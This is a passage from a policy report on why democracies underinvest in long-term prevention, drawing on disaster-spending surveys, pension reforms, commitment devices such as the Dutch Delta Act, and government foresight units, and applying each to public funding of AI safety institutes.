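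Short, one of the three researchers behind the prevention surveys, tells officials they are wrong to assume voters won't reward them for spending on prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he adds that backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it should avoid. This advice is reasonable, but the evidence that voters will reward prevention comes mostly from surveys about hypothetical governors.

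### Do approaching elections cut long-term spending?

Nordhaus's theory also predicts that governments invest less as an election nears. Six of the 57 studies in Ogami's review address this directly, and their findings conflict.

| What researchers measured | Where | Effect of an approaching election |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in renewable energy's share of supply | OECD countries | Slower in election years |
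| Number of climate laws passed | Democracies | Fewer in election years |
| New environmental laws and regulations | 125 countries | Fewer in the year before a legislative election |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | OECD countries | No significant effect |
| House members' votes on environmental bills | United States | More support before an election |
| Local politicians' choices about infrastructure | Canada | No effect found |

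Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. Emissions respond slowly to policy, so they are unlikely to show a one-year effect, while the number of new laws could fall simply because legislatures do less of everything during a campaign. The American result contradicts the theory. Members of Congress who took large donations from the oil and gas industry were more likely to vote against environmental bills most of the time, but moved towards the public's view when they had to face voters. Where voters already want the long-term policy, an election can push politicians towards it.

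Five of the six studies concern climate or the environment, so the Canadian one, by Sheffer and colleagues, is closer to the choice a minister faces over prevention budgets. It found no evidence that an approaching election made local politicians reluctant to invest in infrastructure. But Gilens and colleagues report that the politicians who thought voters looked beyond the short term were more supportive of long-term investment. The evidence that electoral safety helps is more consistent than the evidence on election timing.

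The studies in Ogami's review suggest that voters resist long-term policies more from distrust than from impatience. In an American experiment on pensions, doubts about complicated policies and about whether the government would keep its word put people off more than the delay itself. A later experiment found more support for infrastructure taxes when the rules made it hard for politicians to divert the money. In a Finnish experiment, people accepted policies whose benefits would arrive in five to ten years, but support dropped significantly when the wait was twenty to thirty years.

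### Applying the evidence to AI

Much government spending on present AI harms is preventive, like spending on catastrophic AI risks, and so resembles disaster preparedness more than disaster relief. For example, a unit that takes down scam websites provides a collective benefit, and on Healy and Malhotra's results it should win no more votes than a flood wall. The AI policy that most resembles relief is a refund for people who have already lost money to a voice-cloning scam. If voters behave as they did in the five elections Healy and Malhotra studied, the electoral bias in AI policy should favour compensation over every kind of prevention, including fraud prevention.

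An anti-fraud unit is easier to publicize because it produces regular figures. AISI's work is harder to report, but the institute could publish how many dangerous flaws its testers found in AI systems and how many the companies then fixed. Whether this would win votes is unknown, but it would cost very little and address the problem that the disaster research points to most clearly.

Disaster surveys probably overstate how much voters would support spending to prevent loss of human control over AI. Respondents know that floods happen, but many people doubt that AI could escape human control. The uncertainty and distrust that weakened support for pension reform apply even more strongly to this risk. Support should carry over better to defences against engineered pandemics, because survey respondents in 2023 were about as willing to spend on preventing public health disasters as natural ones.

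Question wording will make a large difference to what any poll on AI priorities shows. People can easily say yes when asked whether the government should do more on AI safety, because the question mentions no tax rise or trade-off. A more useful poll, modelled on the disaster surveys, would ask people what worries them before naming any danger. It would then describe a specific programme against fraud and one against catastrophe, state the tax rise, and have people divide a fixed budget. A minister could compare the answers with actual spending, as one can with the 48% that Americans would give to preparedness.

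The expected date of the danger affects public support as well as the cost-benefit calculation. If the Finnish result holds elsewhere, voters will support protection against a danger they expect in the early 2030s much more readily than against one they expect in 2050. Ministers who believe the shorter forecasts therefore have an easier case to make to the public, provided the public believes them too.

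## Why did some governments pay early for pensions due decades later?

State pensions are the best-studied case of democracies weighing present against future interests. Most are pay-as-you-go, so this year's workers pay for this year's pensioners. Birth rates fell across the rich world after the mid-1960s, so officials knew decades ahead that fewer workers would support more pensioners. A government could raise taxes early and build a reserve, which is a policy investment in Jacobs's sense. It could also pass a law that cut pensions thirty years later, or leave the problem to its successors.

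The US Congress raised taxes early to help fund pensions, in 1977 and 1983, even though the American system gives opponents many chances to block a painful law. Margaret Thatcher's government had a huge majority in Britain in 1986 but mostly deferred the cost.

### Three conditions for paying early

Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, uses the pension history of Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to argue that a government will pay early only if it clears three hurdles:

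1. Electoral safety: ministers must believe they can impose a cost now and keep office. A divided opposition can provide this safety, and so can a visible emergency, because it gives ministers an excuse that voters accept.
2. A predictable return: political leaders must broadly agree that the policy will pay off. In Boston's summary, they must also think the risk of failure is low, which includes the risk that a later government misuses the proceeds.
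3. No easy way to shift the cost: organised groups must be unable to make somebody else bear the future burden.

The least obvious hurdle concerns organised groups. Few voters follow pension forecasts, but employers' federations and trade unions do, because their members will face the bills. Jacobs argues that instead of early investment, these groups prefer what he calls delayed redistribution, a law that moves the future cost onto another group and costs them nothing today.

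Suppose employers face a future pension bill worth £100 billion in today's money, and paying £30 billion into a reserve now would remove it. If the employers' allies run the government and can cut future pensions, employers can avoid the bill without paying anything, so they will oppose the reserve. If trade unions can block the cuts, employers have to choose between paying £30 billion and £100 billion, and the reserve becomes attractive. Similarly, unions that would rather tax employers will find the reserve attractive if employers can block the tax. Investment becomes likely when each side can stop the other from getting its first choice.

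Jacobs expects no reform if ministers are not electorally safe and neither side can shift the cost, so the power to block is not enough by itself.

### Britain and the United States

Thatcher's government at first proposed a large investment. It wanted to abolish the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS), which paid a pension linked to past earnings, and make everyone save through an employer's scheme or a personal account. The state would still owe the pensions people had already earned, while current contributions went into private accounts, so one generation would pay twice. Firms with their own pension schemes would immediately pay three percentage points more in payroll tax, and the Treasury would lose £1 billion in the first year. By 2033 the plan would save £26 billion a year in 1985 prices.

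Employers were the main obstacle. Voters were less of a threat because two parties split the left-wing vote. Employers stood to gain in the long run, since forecasters expected the scheme's contribution rate, which workers and employers shared equally, to rise from 2% of earnings in 1991 to 10.6% in 2033. But they could get much of that saving at no cost if the government cut future pensions instead, and a cabinet with a disciplined majority could ignore the unions and welfare groups that objected. The employers' opposition strengthened the Treasury, which had disliked the upfront cost from the start, and the cabinet changed course.

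The 1986 law kept SERPS but cut its benefits deeply, and the cuts took full effect only in 2010. It made personal accounts voluntary and needed no rise in contributions. Most of the cost fell on people who would retire decades later with smaller pensions. Jacobs stresses that this was not Thatcher's first choice, which suggests that ideology alone doesn't explain the result.

The United States finances Social Security, its public pension programme, with a payroll tax that goes into trust funds, which can pay out only what they hold. By the mid-1970s, high unemployment and inflation had nearly emptied them. President Jimmy Carter and Democratic leaders in the House wanted to add money from general taxation, which would have put more of the burden on business and the affluent. Business groups wanted gradual benefit cuts. Conservatives on the congressional tax committees blocked the use of general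 taxation, and allies of labour and older people blocked the cuts. Both sides thought a collapse of the system would be worse than a compromise, so they settled for a quick rise in payroll taxes that neither had wanted. The increase came to more than 0.4% of GDP a year at first and was the largest peacetime tax increase in the country's history.

The 1977 law failed within five years, as a weak economy had brought the funds close to insolvency again by 1982. The same stalemate followed, with President Ronald Reagan and a Republican Senate facing a Democratic House. The 1983 law brought tax rises forward, taxed the benefits of better-off pensioners and delayed a benefit increase for inflation by six months. These measures cost Americans over half a point of GDP in the years through 1989. The law also deferred some of the burden by scheduling a later retirement age from 2000.

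Political scientists often assume that concentrated power helps governments make painful decisions. In these cases, it helped a government impose losses on a group outside its coalition, which left its allies with no reason to accept a loss themselves. Thatcher could offer employers a better deal than investment, but Carter and Reagan could not do the same for their supporters.

### Canada and Germany

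Canada is a useful test case because its pension plan was in no immediate danger. In the mid-1990s, actuaries projected that the contribution rate would have to rise from 5.6% to 14.2% by 2030. Ontario and Quebec could each veto changes to the plan. Ontario's Conservative government, which had close ties to business, wanted benefit cuts and a 10% cap on contributions. Quebec's government, which had links to labour, rejected most cuts and preferred to raise contributions gradually. In 1998 the two provinces and the federal government agreed to raise the rate to 9.9% within six years, cut benefits modestly and invest the surplus. The federal Liberals were electorally safe because the right was divided. Jacobs concludes that a government can invest without a financial crisis forcing it to.

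Germany shows why a predictable return matters. Inflation in the early 1920s and the currency reform of 1948 had destroyed most of the value of earlier pension reserves, so German politicians had good reason to distrust a large fund. In 1989 the main parties agreed to tie pension increases to wages after tax and to phase in later retirement, but they kept pay-as-you-go financing. The Bundestag passed the law on 9 November, the day the Berlin Wall opened, and reunification soon upset the projections behind it. In 2001 Gerhard Schröder's government trimmed future state pensions and subsidised private saving. Its labour minister, Walter Riester, had first proposed compulsory saving but dropped it after a public outcry, so the cuts applied to everyone while the saving meant to make up for them was voluntary.

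| Reform | Source of electoral safety | Could one side shift the cost? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1977 | Emergency in the trust funds | No | Early tax rise |
| United States, 1983 | Emergency in the trust funds | Mostly no | Early tax rise and benefit cuts, plus a later retirement age |
| Britain, 1986 | Divided opposition | Yes | Deferred cuts |
| Canada, 1998 | Divided opposition | No | Early rise in contributions |

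The cases fit the theory well, but there are only four. To isolate the effect of institutions, Jacobs also chose reforms in which the government already had some electoral safety, so the comparison can't show that safety is necessary. Later studies of electoral competition test that more directly. Electoral safety is also loosely defined, since a full-blown crisis counts as safety in one country and a split opposition in another. A researcher who looks hard enough at a successful reform will probably find something that protected the government.

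### What happened to the 1983 reserve

Jacobs reports that the 1983 law was projected to keep Social Security solvent until 2060. In *Testimony by Stephen C. Goss* (2023), the system's chief actuary put the expected date in the mid-2050s. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* now projects that the combined reserves will run out in 2034. That date assumes that Congress lets the retirement fund draw on the separate disability fund. Otherwise, the retirement fund would run out in 2032, and incoming tax would then cover 78% of retirement benefits.

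The forecast was wrong partly because pay rose much faster at the top than elsewhere, and the payroll tax applies only up to a yearly earnings limit. The tax covered about 90% of earnings in 1982 but only 82.5% by 2000, which cut revenue by about 8%. The deep recession of 2007–09 and the slow recovery caused most of the rest of the error. Ageing did not cause it, since the population's age structure, according to Goss, developed much as the actuaries had forecast.

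A second measure, the average gap between income and cost over the next 75 years, has worsened for a different reason. It went from a surplus of 0.02% of taxable payroll in 1983 to a deficit of 4.42% in 2026. *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) attributes 56% of that change to the passage of time. Each annual report adds one more distant year to the calculation, and those years are deep in deficit. The analytic horizon shaped the law, which balanced the books only to the late 2050s, so the gap would have reopened even if every forecast had come true. Changes in population forecasts account for only 12%, and nearly all of that came in 2026, when the trustees lowered their assumption about future births.

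It is also disputed how far ahead Congress was planning in 1983. In *Social Security Financing Reform*, a study for Congress's research service, Koitz (1997) found very little evidence that legislators intended to save for the retirement of the baby boomers, the large generation born after the Second World War. Their main aim was to avoid another insolvency in the 1980s. The committees asked for pessimistic projections for those years and built in a cushion, but used intermediate assumptions for the long run because pessimistic ones would have looked like an attack on the system. Koitz adds that few legislators understood that decades of surpluses would be followed by decades of deficits.

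This seriously weakens the case that the 1983 reform was far-sighted, because Jacobs defines a policy choice by the trade-off politicians believed they were making. On Koitz's account, they believed they were making pensions safe for about a decade, and the large reserve was mostly a by-product. Canada's 1998 reform, which began with a projection for 2030, is better evidence that governments sometimes pay for the distant future on purpose.

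The years since 1983 also weaken the case that the United States acted with foresight. The Social Security Administration (2026) notes that every report since the early 1990s has put the depletion date between 2029 and 2042, and every report since 2012 between 2033 and 2035. Few long-term problems have such stable forecasts, and the veto points that led to compromise in 1983 are still in place, yet Congress has not passed another major reform. On Jacobs's theory, it has lacked the electoral cover that an emergency provides. That emergency is now due within a single term of office, since the senators elected last month will still be serving when the retirement fund is due to run out.

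### Do governments respond to forecasts or to recessions?

Beetsma and Romp (2021), in *OECD Pension Reform*, looked for the triggers of pension reform in 23 rich countries between 1970 and 2017. They classified each year in each country by whether the government had passed a law that made pensions less generous, passed only laws that made them more generous, or passed neither. Then they estimated how economic conditions and population forecasts changed the odds of each outcome.

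The economy mattered most for timing. One extra percentage point of growth made a pension cut 1.4 points less likely, while one extra point of unemployment made it 1.5 points more likely. A government deficit larger by 1% of GDP made it 0.9 points more likely. New forecasts of a country's own ageing had little or no effect, but over time cuts became more common as the average forecast for all 23 countries worsened. Governments seem to have recognised the general problem of ageing, then waited for a downturn before acting.

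Beetsma and Romp explain the delay with a simple model. Any reform has a fixed political cost, K. Let F be the immediate gain from setting pensions at today's ideal level, and let π be the weight that a government gives to next year, which falls if it might lose office. Then:

- if F ≤ (1 − π)K, the government waits;
- if F > (1 + π)K, the government reforms now.

Forecasts can change the decision only when F lies between these limits. In the model, a government certain to stay in office has a π of about 0.98, so the range runs from 0.02K to 1.98K. If it has a 50% chance of losing power each year, π is about 0.49 and the range shrinks to between 0.51K and 1.49K. Forecasts can therefore change the decision over a wider range when a government is electorally safe, as Jacobs would expect, but a safe government may still wait. A recession will probably force a reform before the pension problem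 becomes urgent, so the government has little reason to suffer the political damage of reform twice.

This evidence is about when governments act and reveals little about who pays. The data count a gradual rise in the retirement age as a cut, just like a sudden benefit reduction, and may not count an early tax rise without benefit cuts at all. The study therefore doesn't contradict Jacobs's account of why Britain and the United States chose different kinds of reform. It suggests that short-term pressure usually determines when governments act, even when everyone can see the problem coming.

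### What the pension cases imply for AI

The pension studies do not discuss AI, so applying their conditions to it is inference. A predictable return is the hardest condition to meet. In 1983 everyone who would reach 65 before 2048 had already been born, but the actuaries still missed the depletion date by two decades. For loss of control over AI, both the probability of harm and the effect of spending are still guesses, so leaders who can't agree on the return have an easy reason to delay. Pandemic defences have a historical record, so they should meet this condition more easily.

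Organised interests also differ between pensions and AI. In the American pension fights, unions and employers both expected to lose if nothing changed. AI companies earn money under the current rules, and the people a catastrophe would hurt are not comparably organised. In a system with many veto points, companies that oppose a testing rule could block it at any one of them. A centralised government could pass the rule more easily, but it could also spare the companies by funding safety research from general taxation. Under Jacobs's theory, investment should be more likely when nobody can shift the harm onto others, which is one reason for hope, since an AI catastrophe would hurt the companies too. But a company that releases a system early keeps most of the profit and bears only a small part of the added risk, so companies are more likely to accept a rule that also binds their competitors.

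Electoral safety might come from a large majority or from a frightening incident. Waiting for an incident is tolerable with pensions, because a recession usually provides a warning and late reform still works, though it costs more. With AI, there may be no smaller warning before a catastrophe, and if people permanently lose control of a system, a later government can't fix the mistake.

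## How have long-term programmes survived changes of government?

A government that funds a programme with distant benefits relies on its successors to finish it. Suppose a research programme needs fifteen years to produce anything useful and faces three elections in that time. If each election brings a 30% chance of cancellation, the programme has a 34% chance of finishing. A commitment device, meaning a law, fund or independent body that makes a programme hard for a later government to drop, might halve the risk at each election to 15%. That would raise the chance of finishing to 61%, so the same spending would have about 1.8 times the expected benefit. For work that faces only one election, the device would raise the chance from 70% to 85%, a much smaller gain.

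Nobody has good estimates of these percentages for real programmes. In most democracies an ordinary majority can repeal the law that protects a programme, so the law can protect it only by making repeal slow, public or expensive.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

In 2007 the Dutch government asked a commission led by former minister Cees Veerman how the country could stay safe from floods and drought over the next 50 and 100 years. As the Delta Programme recounts, the commission reported in 2008 that the situation was urgent, though not acute. The cabinet adopted its twelve recommendations, and the House of Representatives passed the resulting law unanimously, according to Dutch Water Sector's *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change*. The law took effect in January 2012.

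The Dutch Delta Act creates a yearly programme of works, a fund to pay for them and a commissioner to keep them moving, according to the Delta Programme's English text, *Delta Act water safety and fresh water supply* (2011). The cabinet appoints the commissioner for up to seven years, renewable once, while a parliament normally lasts four years. The commissioner proposes each year's programme, and the government must state how it took the proposal into account. The minister then sends the programme to both chambers with the fund's budget. The programme sets out six years of measures in as much detail as possible and another twelve in outline.

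The Delta Fund's income comes mainly from the infrastructure ministry's budget. Unspent money carries over to the next year, so a delayed dike does not lose its funding. The Delta Programme's *What is set down in the Delta Act* puts the fund at an average of more than €1.25 billion a year until 2037, with almost 45% going on maintenance, management and overheads. The government extends the fund by one year every year, so its horizon stays roughly constant, whereas a parliament's shrinks until the next election.

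The delta commissioner has no veto. He works under the minister, and the cabinet can dismiss him. A government could halve the programme in the next budget, but it would have to do so in front of parliament, with the commissioner's advice on the record. According to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), Commissioner Co Verdaas used that position in September 2026, a week before budget day, to say that spending on water and climate-proofing had to rise from about 1% of GDP, just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%. He also wanted preparations to start now for replacing the storm barrier that protects Rotterdam.

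The Delta Programme has outlasted five general elections, but its funding has fallen behind the need. The programme's *Delta Fund* estimates that €27.4 billion is available until 2050 and €30.8 billion is needed. Its general overview puts these figures at €29 billion and €38 billion, which leaves almost a quarter of the programme unfunded. Neither estimate is dated, but the second is probably later, since costs have been rising.

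It is hard to say how much of this durability comes from the Act. A unanimous vote suggests that Dutch parties would have kept building flood defences anyway, in a country where the 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people. Much of the money also never depended on the cabinet, because regional water authorities have elected boards and raise their own taxes. The Act probably did more to protect planning, by letting engineers and contractors see their budget years ahead.

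### HS2 and Britain's ten-year strategy

High Speed Two (HS2), a railway planned to link London with Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds, had no comparable protection. Acts of Parliament allowed ministers to build the line as far as Crewe but did not oblige them to, and the money came from ordinary departmental budgets. A Labour government started the project in 2009, and the Conservative-led coalition kept it after 2010. In October 2023, Rishi Sunak, the fifth Conservative prime minister in a row, cancelled everything beyond Birmingham (Phase 2) in a conference speech.

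Phase 2 was cheap to cancel. The National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024) notes that no substantive construction had begun on it, and that the company building the railway expected to close it down within three years for up to £100 million. The London to Birmingham section was already under construction and survived, despite a much worse record. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) reports that this section will cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion, and that the full line will open between 2040 and 2043. Even excluding inflation, the lower figure is more than double the 2020 estimate. By March 2026 the whole programme had spent £46.8 billion.

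This spending works as an unintended commitment device. The Department for Transport estimates that finishing the line will return between £1.50 and £6.40 for every pound. Under Treasury rules, this estimate excludes money already spent and counts the cost of abandoning the works, such as making the land safe. At today's costs, the estimated return when work began in 2020 would have been 30p to 40p per pound. A programme can therefore be worth finishing even if it was not worth starting, which protects bad projects as well as good ones from cancellation.

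Cancelling part of a long-term project can also reduce the value of the rest. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) repeats the committee's 2024 finding that the railway was very poor value without its northern leg. HS2's trains will now continue on older track to stations too short for the planned 400-metre trains. If the company runs 200-metre trains instead, they will have fewer seats than the trains on the route today.

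The cancelled northern leg of HS2 may still be revived. In January 2026 the government decided to keep some of the Phase 2 land for a future line between Birmingham and Manchester, and Vickers (2026), in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link*, describes Andy Burnham's government as planning to restore the link. Nearly three years after the cancellation, the Department for Transport had still not published a strategy for disposing of the unwanted land, and this delay helped to preserve an option that a quick sale would have closed.

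Britain is currently trying to provide stability through a ten-year infrastructure strategy, which the government published in June 2025 and backed with at least £725 billion. The government's *10 Year Infrastructure Strategy Working Paper* describes how ministers set capital budgets for at least five years and extend them every two years, so a new budget begins before the old one runs out. The strategy also sets priorities for ten years. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, oversees it. NISTA sits inside the Treasury, the department most likely to want savings, and a later chancellor can change the whole arrangement without legislation.

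The best protection for NISTA's pipeline of planned projects may be commercial, because firms that hire and train for those projects will complain if a minister drops them. NISTA enlarged the pipeline by £73 billion on 2 December (NISTA, *Infrastructure Pipeline includes £73 bn more investment supporting skills, jobs and growth*, 2026). This protection takes years to build, however, and in *Burnham's 10-year plan is already running out of time* (2026), Wilson doubts that a ten-year plan is much use to a prime minister with two and a half years left to carry it out.

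New Zealand has tried to get the opposition's agreement to a long-term plan before a change of government. In June 2026, an election year, its government accepted all sixteen recommendations of an independent thirty-year infrastructure plan, three of them in principle. The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to Infrastructure Plan* (2026) says that the Labour and Green infrastructure spokespeople wrote forewords endorsing the plan and, broadly, the government's response. The forewords aren't binding, but they make it harder for the spokespeople to drop the plan if they take office.

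Establishing an independent adviser by statute does not guarantee its survival, even when the party that created it is in power. In 2015, the Labor government of the Australian state of Victoria created Infrastructure Victoria by statute to write a thirty-year strategy. *Victoria is cutting planned spending on infrastructure* (Fensham, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a Labor government was winding it up while looking for savings, including $2 billion from a suburban rail line.

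### The UK Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act of 2008 relies on legal duties and provides no money for cutting emissions. Ministers must set a limit on national emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years before it starts. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level, and ministers who choose a different one must explain why to Parliament.

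Only a handful of MPs voted against Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, and it has survived under Labour, coalition and Conservative governments. Britain met the first three carbon budgets, which ran to the end of 2022, although the financial crisis and the pandemic helped by cutting emissions. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court found the government's plans for meeting later budgets unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. But the Act limits total emissions and leaves the means to ministers, so Sunak's government could still delay the ban on new petrol cars by five years in 2023.

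The agreement between the parties broke down in October 2025, when Kemi Badenoch, as Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. The seventh carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, was due by the end of June 2026, and the Climate Change Committee had advised a cut of 87% from 1990 levels. Setting budgets twelve years ahead doesn't protect them from repeal. Ministers set the fifth budget in 2016 for 2028 to 2032, and a government elected in 2029 could repeal the Act while that budget was still running. But repeal would need a bill, debates in both Houses and a public argument about what should replace the Act, which is far more than Sunak needed to cancel the northern leg of HS2.

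### Offices for future generations

Some countries have created an official to speak for people who cannot yet vote. The three best-known offices had quite different powers.

| Office | What it could do | What it could not do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | See bills, demand information from public bodies, ask for time to prepare an opinion | Veto a bill; it had no remit over defence or foreign affairs | The Knesset appointed no successor after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, then abolished the office in 2010 |
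| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop, seek the suspension of official decisions, take part in court cases | Veto laws or budgets | From 2012 a new constitutional order reduced the post to a deputy within a general human rights office |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Review how public bodies take account of the long term and recommend changes, which they must follow or explain why not | Stop a project or overturn a decision | Still in place |

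The Israeli commission could ask for more time, which can be a serious power even without a veto, because a finance minister who needs a budget law by a deadline has to take a request for delay seriously. Members of the Knesset came to resent the interference and complained about the commission's cost. Hungary's office could obstruct particular building projects and factories. It lost its independence after one party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and rewrote the constitution.

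The Welsh commissioner works mainly by persuasion. The first, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, and the First Minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage. Nobody can say how much Howe's opposition contributed. Labour also led the Welsh government throughout the Act's first decade, so the office's survival is weak evidence of how it would fare under a hostile government.

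In these three cases the offices with more power to obstruct did worse. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's government was weakening many independent institutions at the time. The pattern still makes sense, since ministers have no reason to abolish an office that never obstructs them. Tyler John, a philosopher who reviewed about 40 proposals for making politics less short-sighted, also notes that later leaders have often repealed institutions of this kind.

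### What comparative studies find

The wider research, which Ogami reviews, suggests that a programme's survival depends more on the political conditions around it than on its legal design. Jacques (2021) found that when rich democracies cut their deficits, the share of spending that went to physical investment, including infrastructure and research and development, fell. Education, childcare and job programmes held up better. Jacques argues that governments under pressure protect spending that benefits voters soon, which childcare does much faster than a laboratory. Seidl (2023) found, by contrast, that education suffered along with research when the economy was weak.

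Power-sharing between parties helps long-term programmes survive. Lindvall (2017) argues that where coalitions or minority governments are frequent, parties expect to keep some influence after the next election, either in office or as a partner whose votes the government needs. They can accept losses now because they expect to be able to stop others from taking the later benefits. In a Swedish survey, local politicians who saw little risk of policies being reversed were less likely to see a conflict between long-term investment and winning votes.

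Power-sharing may explain why the Delta Programme, which coalition cabinets have run throughout, has fared better than HS2, which a single-party government cut. It fits Israel badly, because coalitions there let the commission lapse. Power-sharing protects programmes that the parties want, and few Israeli parties seem to have wanted the commission.

The other condition is bargaining with organised interests. Finnegan (2022) found that rich democracies in which the state routinely negotiates with business and labour invest more in climate policy. Negotiation lets governments compensate the groups that lose from a policy, and groups that helped to write it have less reason to attack it later. These are statistical associations between whole political systems, and countries that negotiate well differ in many other ways. A government can't adopt Dutch coalition politics to protect one budget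 line, but it can copy parts of the approach, such as getting the opposition's signature, as New Zealand did, or involving the affected firms in the design.

### What commitment devices would mean for AI

Publicly funded AI safety work has most of the features that make a programme easy to cut. It is research, its results are hard to see, and cancelling it leaves almost nothing half-built. Closing an institute that tests AI models would cost a few months' salaries and some contracts for computing power, so it would be much more like cancelling HS2's Phase 2 than abandoning the tunnels under London. The specialists would find other jobs within weeks, so a later government could not get the team back by reversing the decision.

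Existing AI safety institutes began with little legal protection. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it and removed bias from its focus simply by announcing the changes. In the United States, a new president revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The American institute stayed open, but with a new name and a remit that put more weight on competitiveness. Both cases suggest that governments are more likely to redirect such institutes than to close them.

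An AI institute established by law would be harder to redirect. A law on the Dutch model could give the institute's director a seven-year term, require a yearly programme to go to parliament with its budget, and oblige ministers to respond publicly to the director's advice. The Dutch Delta commissioner can also demand information from ministers. An AI institute would need the power to demand it from companies, since they hold the models and the test results. That power would make the institute more useful but would also bring it stronger opposition.

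Multi-year funds can be rolling promises or endowments. A rolling promise, like the Delta Fund, commits the government to a stream of payments and lets unspent money carry over, but a new finance minister can cut future payments. An endowment is paid in full at the start. If a government gave an institute £600 million for six years, its successor could take the money back only by passing a law. That makes an endowment safer, but it is much harder to get a treasury to approve one, because the whole cost falls on the government that agrees to it. An endowment also removes parliament's easiest way to punish an institute that does bad work. A sensible compromise would endow the core staff and computing for a few years and fund the rest through ordinary budgets.

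Automatic triggers let governments decide on a response before it is needed. A law could say that if tests find a model able to give serious help in making a biological weapon, funding for detection and vaccines rises by a fixed amount and developers have to meet stricter security rules. Ministers can agree to this more easily while the cost is hypothetical. However, if the institute that runs the tests also receives the extra money, it has a reason to find alarming results, so a separate body should receive the money or confirm the finding.

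Legislatures also override automatic triggers. Since 2010, American law has provided for automatic spending cuts when new laws add to the deficit, but Congress had prevented them every time up to the end of 2025. The limit on Social Security's trust funds worked in 1977 and 1983 because doing nothing would have hurt both sides. An AI law could try to create the same condition by barring companies from releasing the most capable models until the institute has tested them. Delays would then cost the companies money, so they would have reason to lobby for a well-staffed institute, but equally strong reason to lobby for quick and lenient tests.

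### Proposals for reform and the objections

Broader reforms would apply to all long-term policy, including AI. John favours "posterity impact assessments", which would require governments to estimate how a proposal would affect later generations, as they already do for the environment. Lord Bird promoted a British bill that would have required such estimates for 25 years ahead. John would set no time limit, because politicians could delay a policy's burdens until just after any cut-off. He would also want courts or public sanctions to enforce the duty. Another proposal would create futures assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens hear from experts and advise on behalf of future people. Members would serve short, well-paid terms, which should make them harder to corrupt.

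Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* supports giving future generations political representation through commissioners or parliamentary committees, but its researchers are uncertain how much short-termism harms the long-term future and how far reform would change policy. The Welsh and Israeli records do not settle either question.

The democratic objection is that unelected officials should not bind voters. Nobody can ask future people what they want, so a commissioner who speaks for them may be speaking for a profession or a cause. This is a strong argument against giving such officials a veto, but it applies less to the measures that have lasted, which mostly require governments to explain themselves. Voters who dislike the Climate Change Act can elect a party that promises to repeal it. It is also unclear whether voters want to be free to cut prevention, since many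 say they prefer prevention to relief. Futures assemblies partly meet the objection because their members are ordinary citizens, but those members are chosen by lot and so have no mandate to overrule a parliament.

For AI the risk of commitments going stale worries me less than outright cancellation only where the law fixes the right things.

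## What have government foresight units achieved?

Foresight units are public bodies that study possible futures, usually ten or more years ahead. Commitment devices protect programmes that a government has already chosen, whereas foresight units are supposed to help earlier, by showing ministers which distant problems deserve a programme. They lengthen a government's analytic horizon but not its political or fiscal horizons, so a minister may receive a good forecast but have no budget to act on it and no electoral reason to find one.

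That is roughly what happened with pandemics before 2020. With AI, a British foresight paper appeared a day before the prime minister announced the institute now called AISI. The paper is the best candidate for foresight that changed spending on AI risk, though the timing counts against it.

### How foresight works

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change, such as an unusual cluster of disease or a sharp fall in the cost of a technology. Scenarios are detailed descriptions of several possible futures. In a stress test, officials work out how a policy would perform in each of those futures.

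*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on science, developed its scenarios. In 2023 its staff picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: AI capability, access to AI, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. Staff then wrote a story about the years to 2030 for each of the five. A department planning a retraining scheme, for example, can use the scenarios to check whether the scheme would still help if AI destroyed far more jobs than it expects.

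GO-Science gives no probabilities for the scenarios because it treats their likelihood as outside the project's scope. That is reasonable under deep uncertainty, but it makes funding harder to justify. A scenario describes the size of the loss, but a cost-benefit test also needs the catastrophe's annual probability and the share of the risk that a programme removes.

Scenarios are also hard to prove wrong, because one of five contrasting futures will usually resemble what happens. A fairer test is whether a unit singled out a particular danger early and described it well enough for somebody to act.

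### Where the units sit

The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study of eight countries, reported a central foresight unit in all but the United States. Units close to the centre of power had more influence. But officials in other departments often found the central unit's work too remote from their immediate problems.

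Other governments cite Singapore's foresight system more often than any other. Its Ministry of Defence was using scenario planning by the 1980s, and the work moved to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995. The Centre for Strategic Futures, set up in 2010, coordinates foresight across ministries. According to the School of International Futures, the centre works on near-term questions as well as distant ones, partly to keep the support of the officials it serves. Civil servants learn foresight early in their careers, and the skill counts towards promotion. In 2010 the Ministry of Finance also gained a Strategic Foresight Unit to bring futures work into ministries' budgeting.

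Finland's parliament has a foresight committee of 17 MPs, the Committee for the Future. It began as a temporary body in 1993, after a deep economic downturn, and became permanent in 2001. In each parliamentary term the Prime Minister's Office produces a Government Report on the Future, and the committee responds to it. Government and opposition MPs therefore debate the same long-term document. Because the committee belongs to parliament, an incoming prime minister can't close it by reorganising a ministry.

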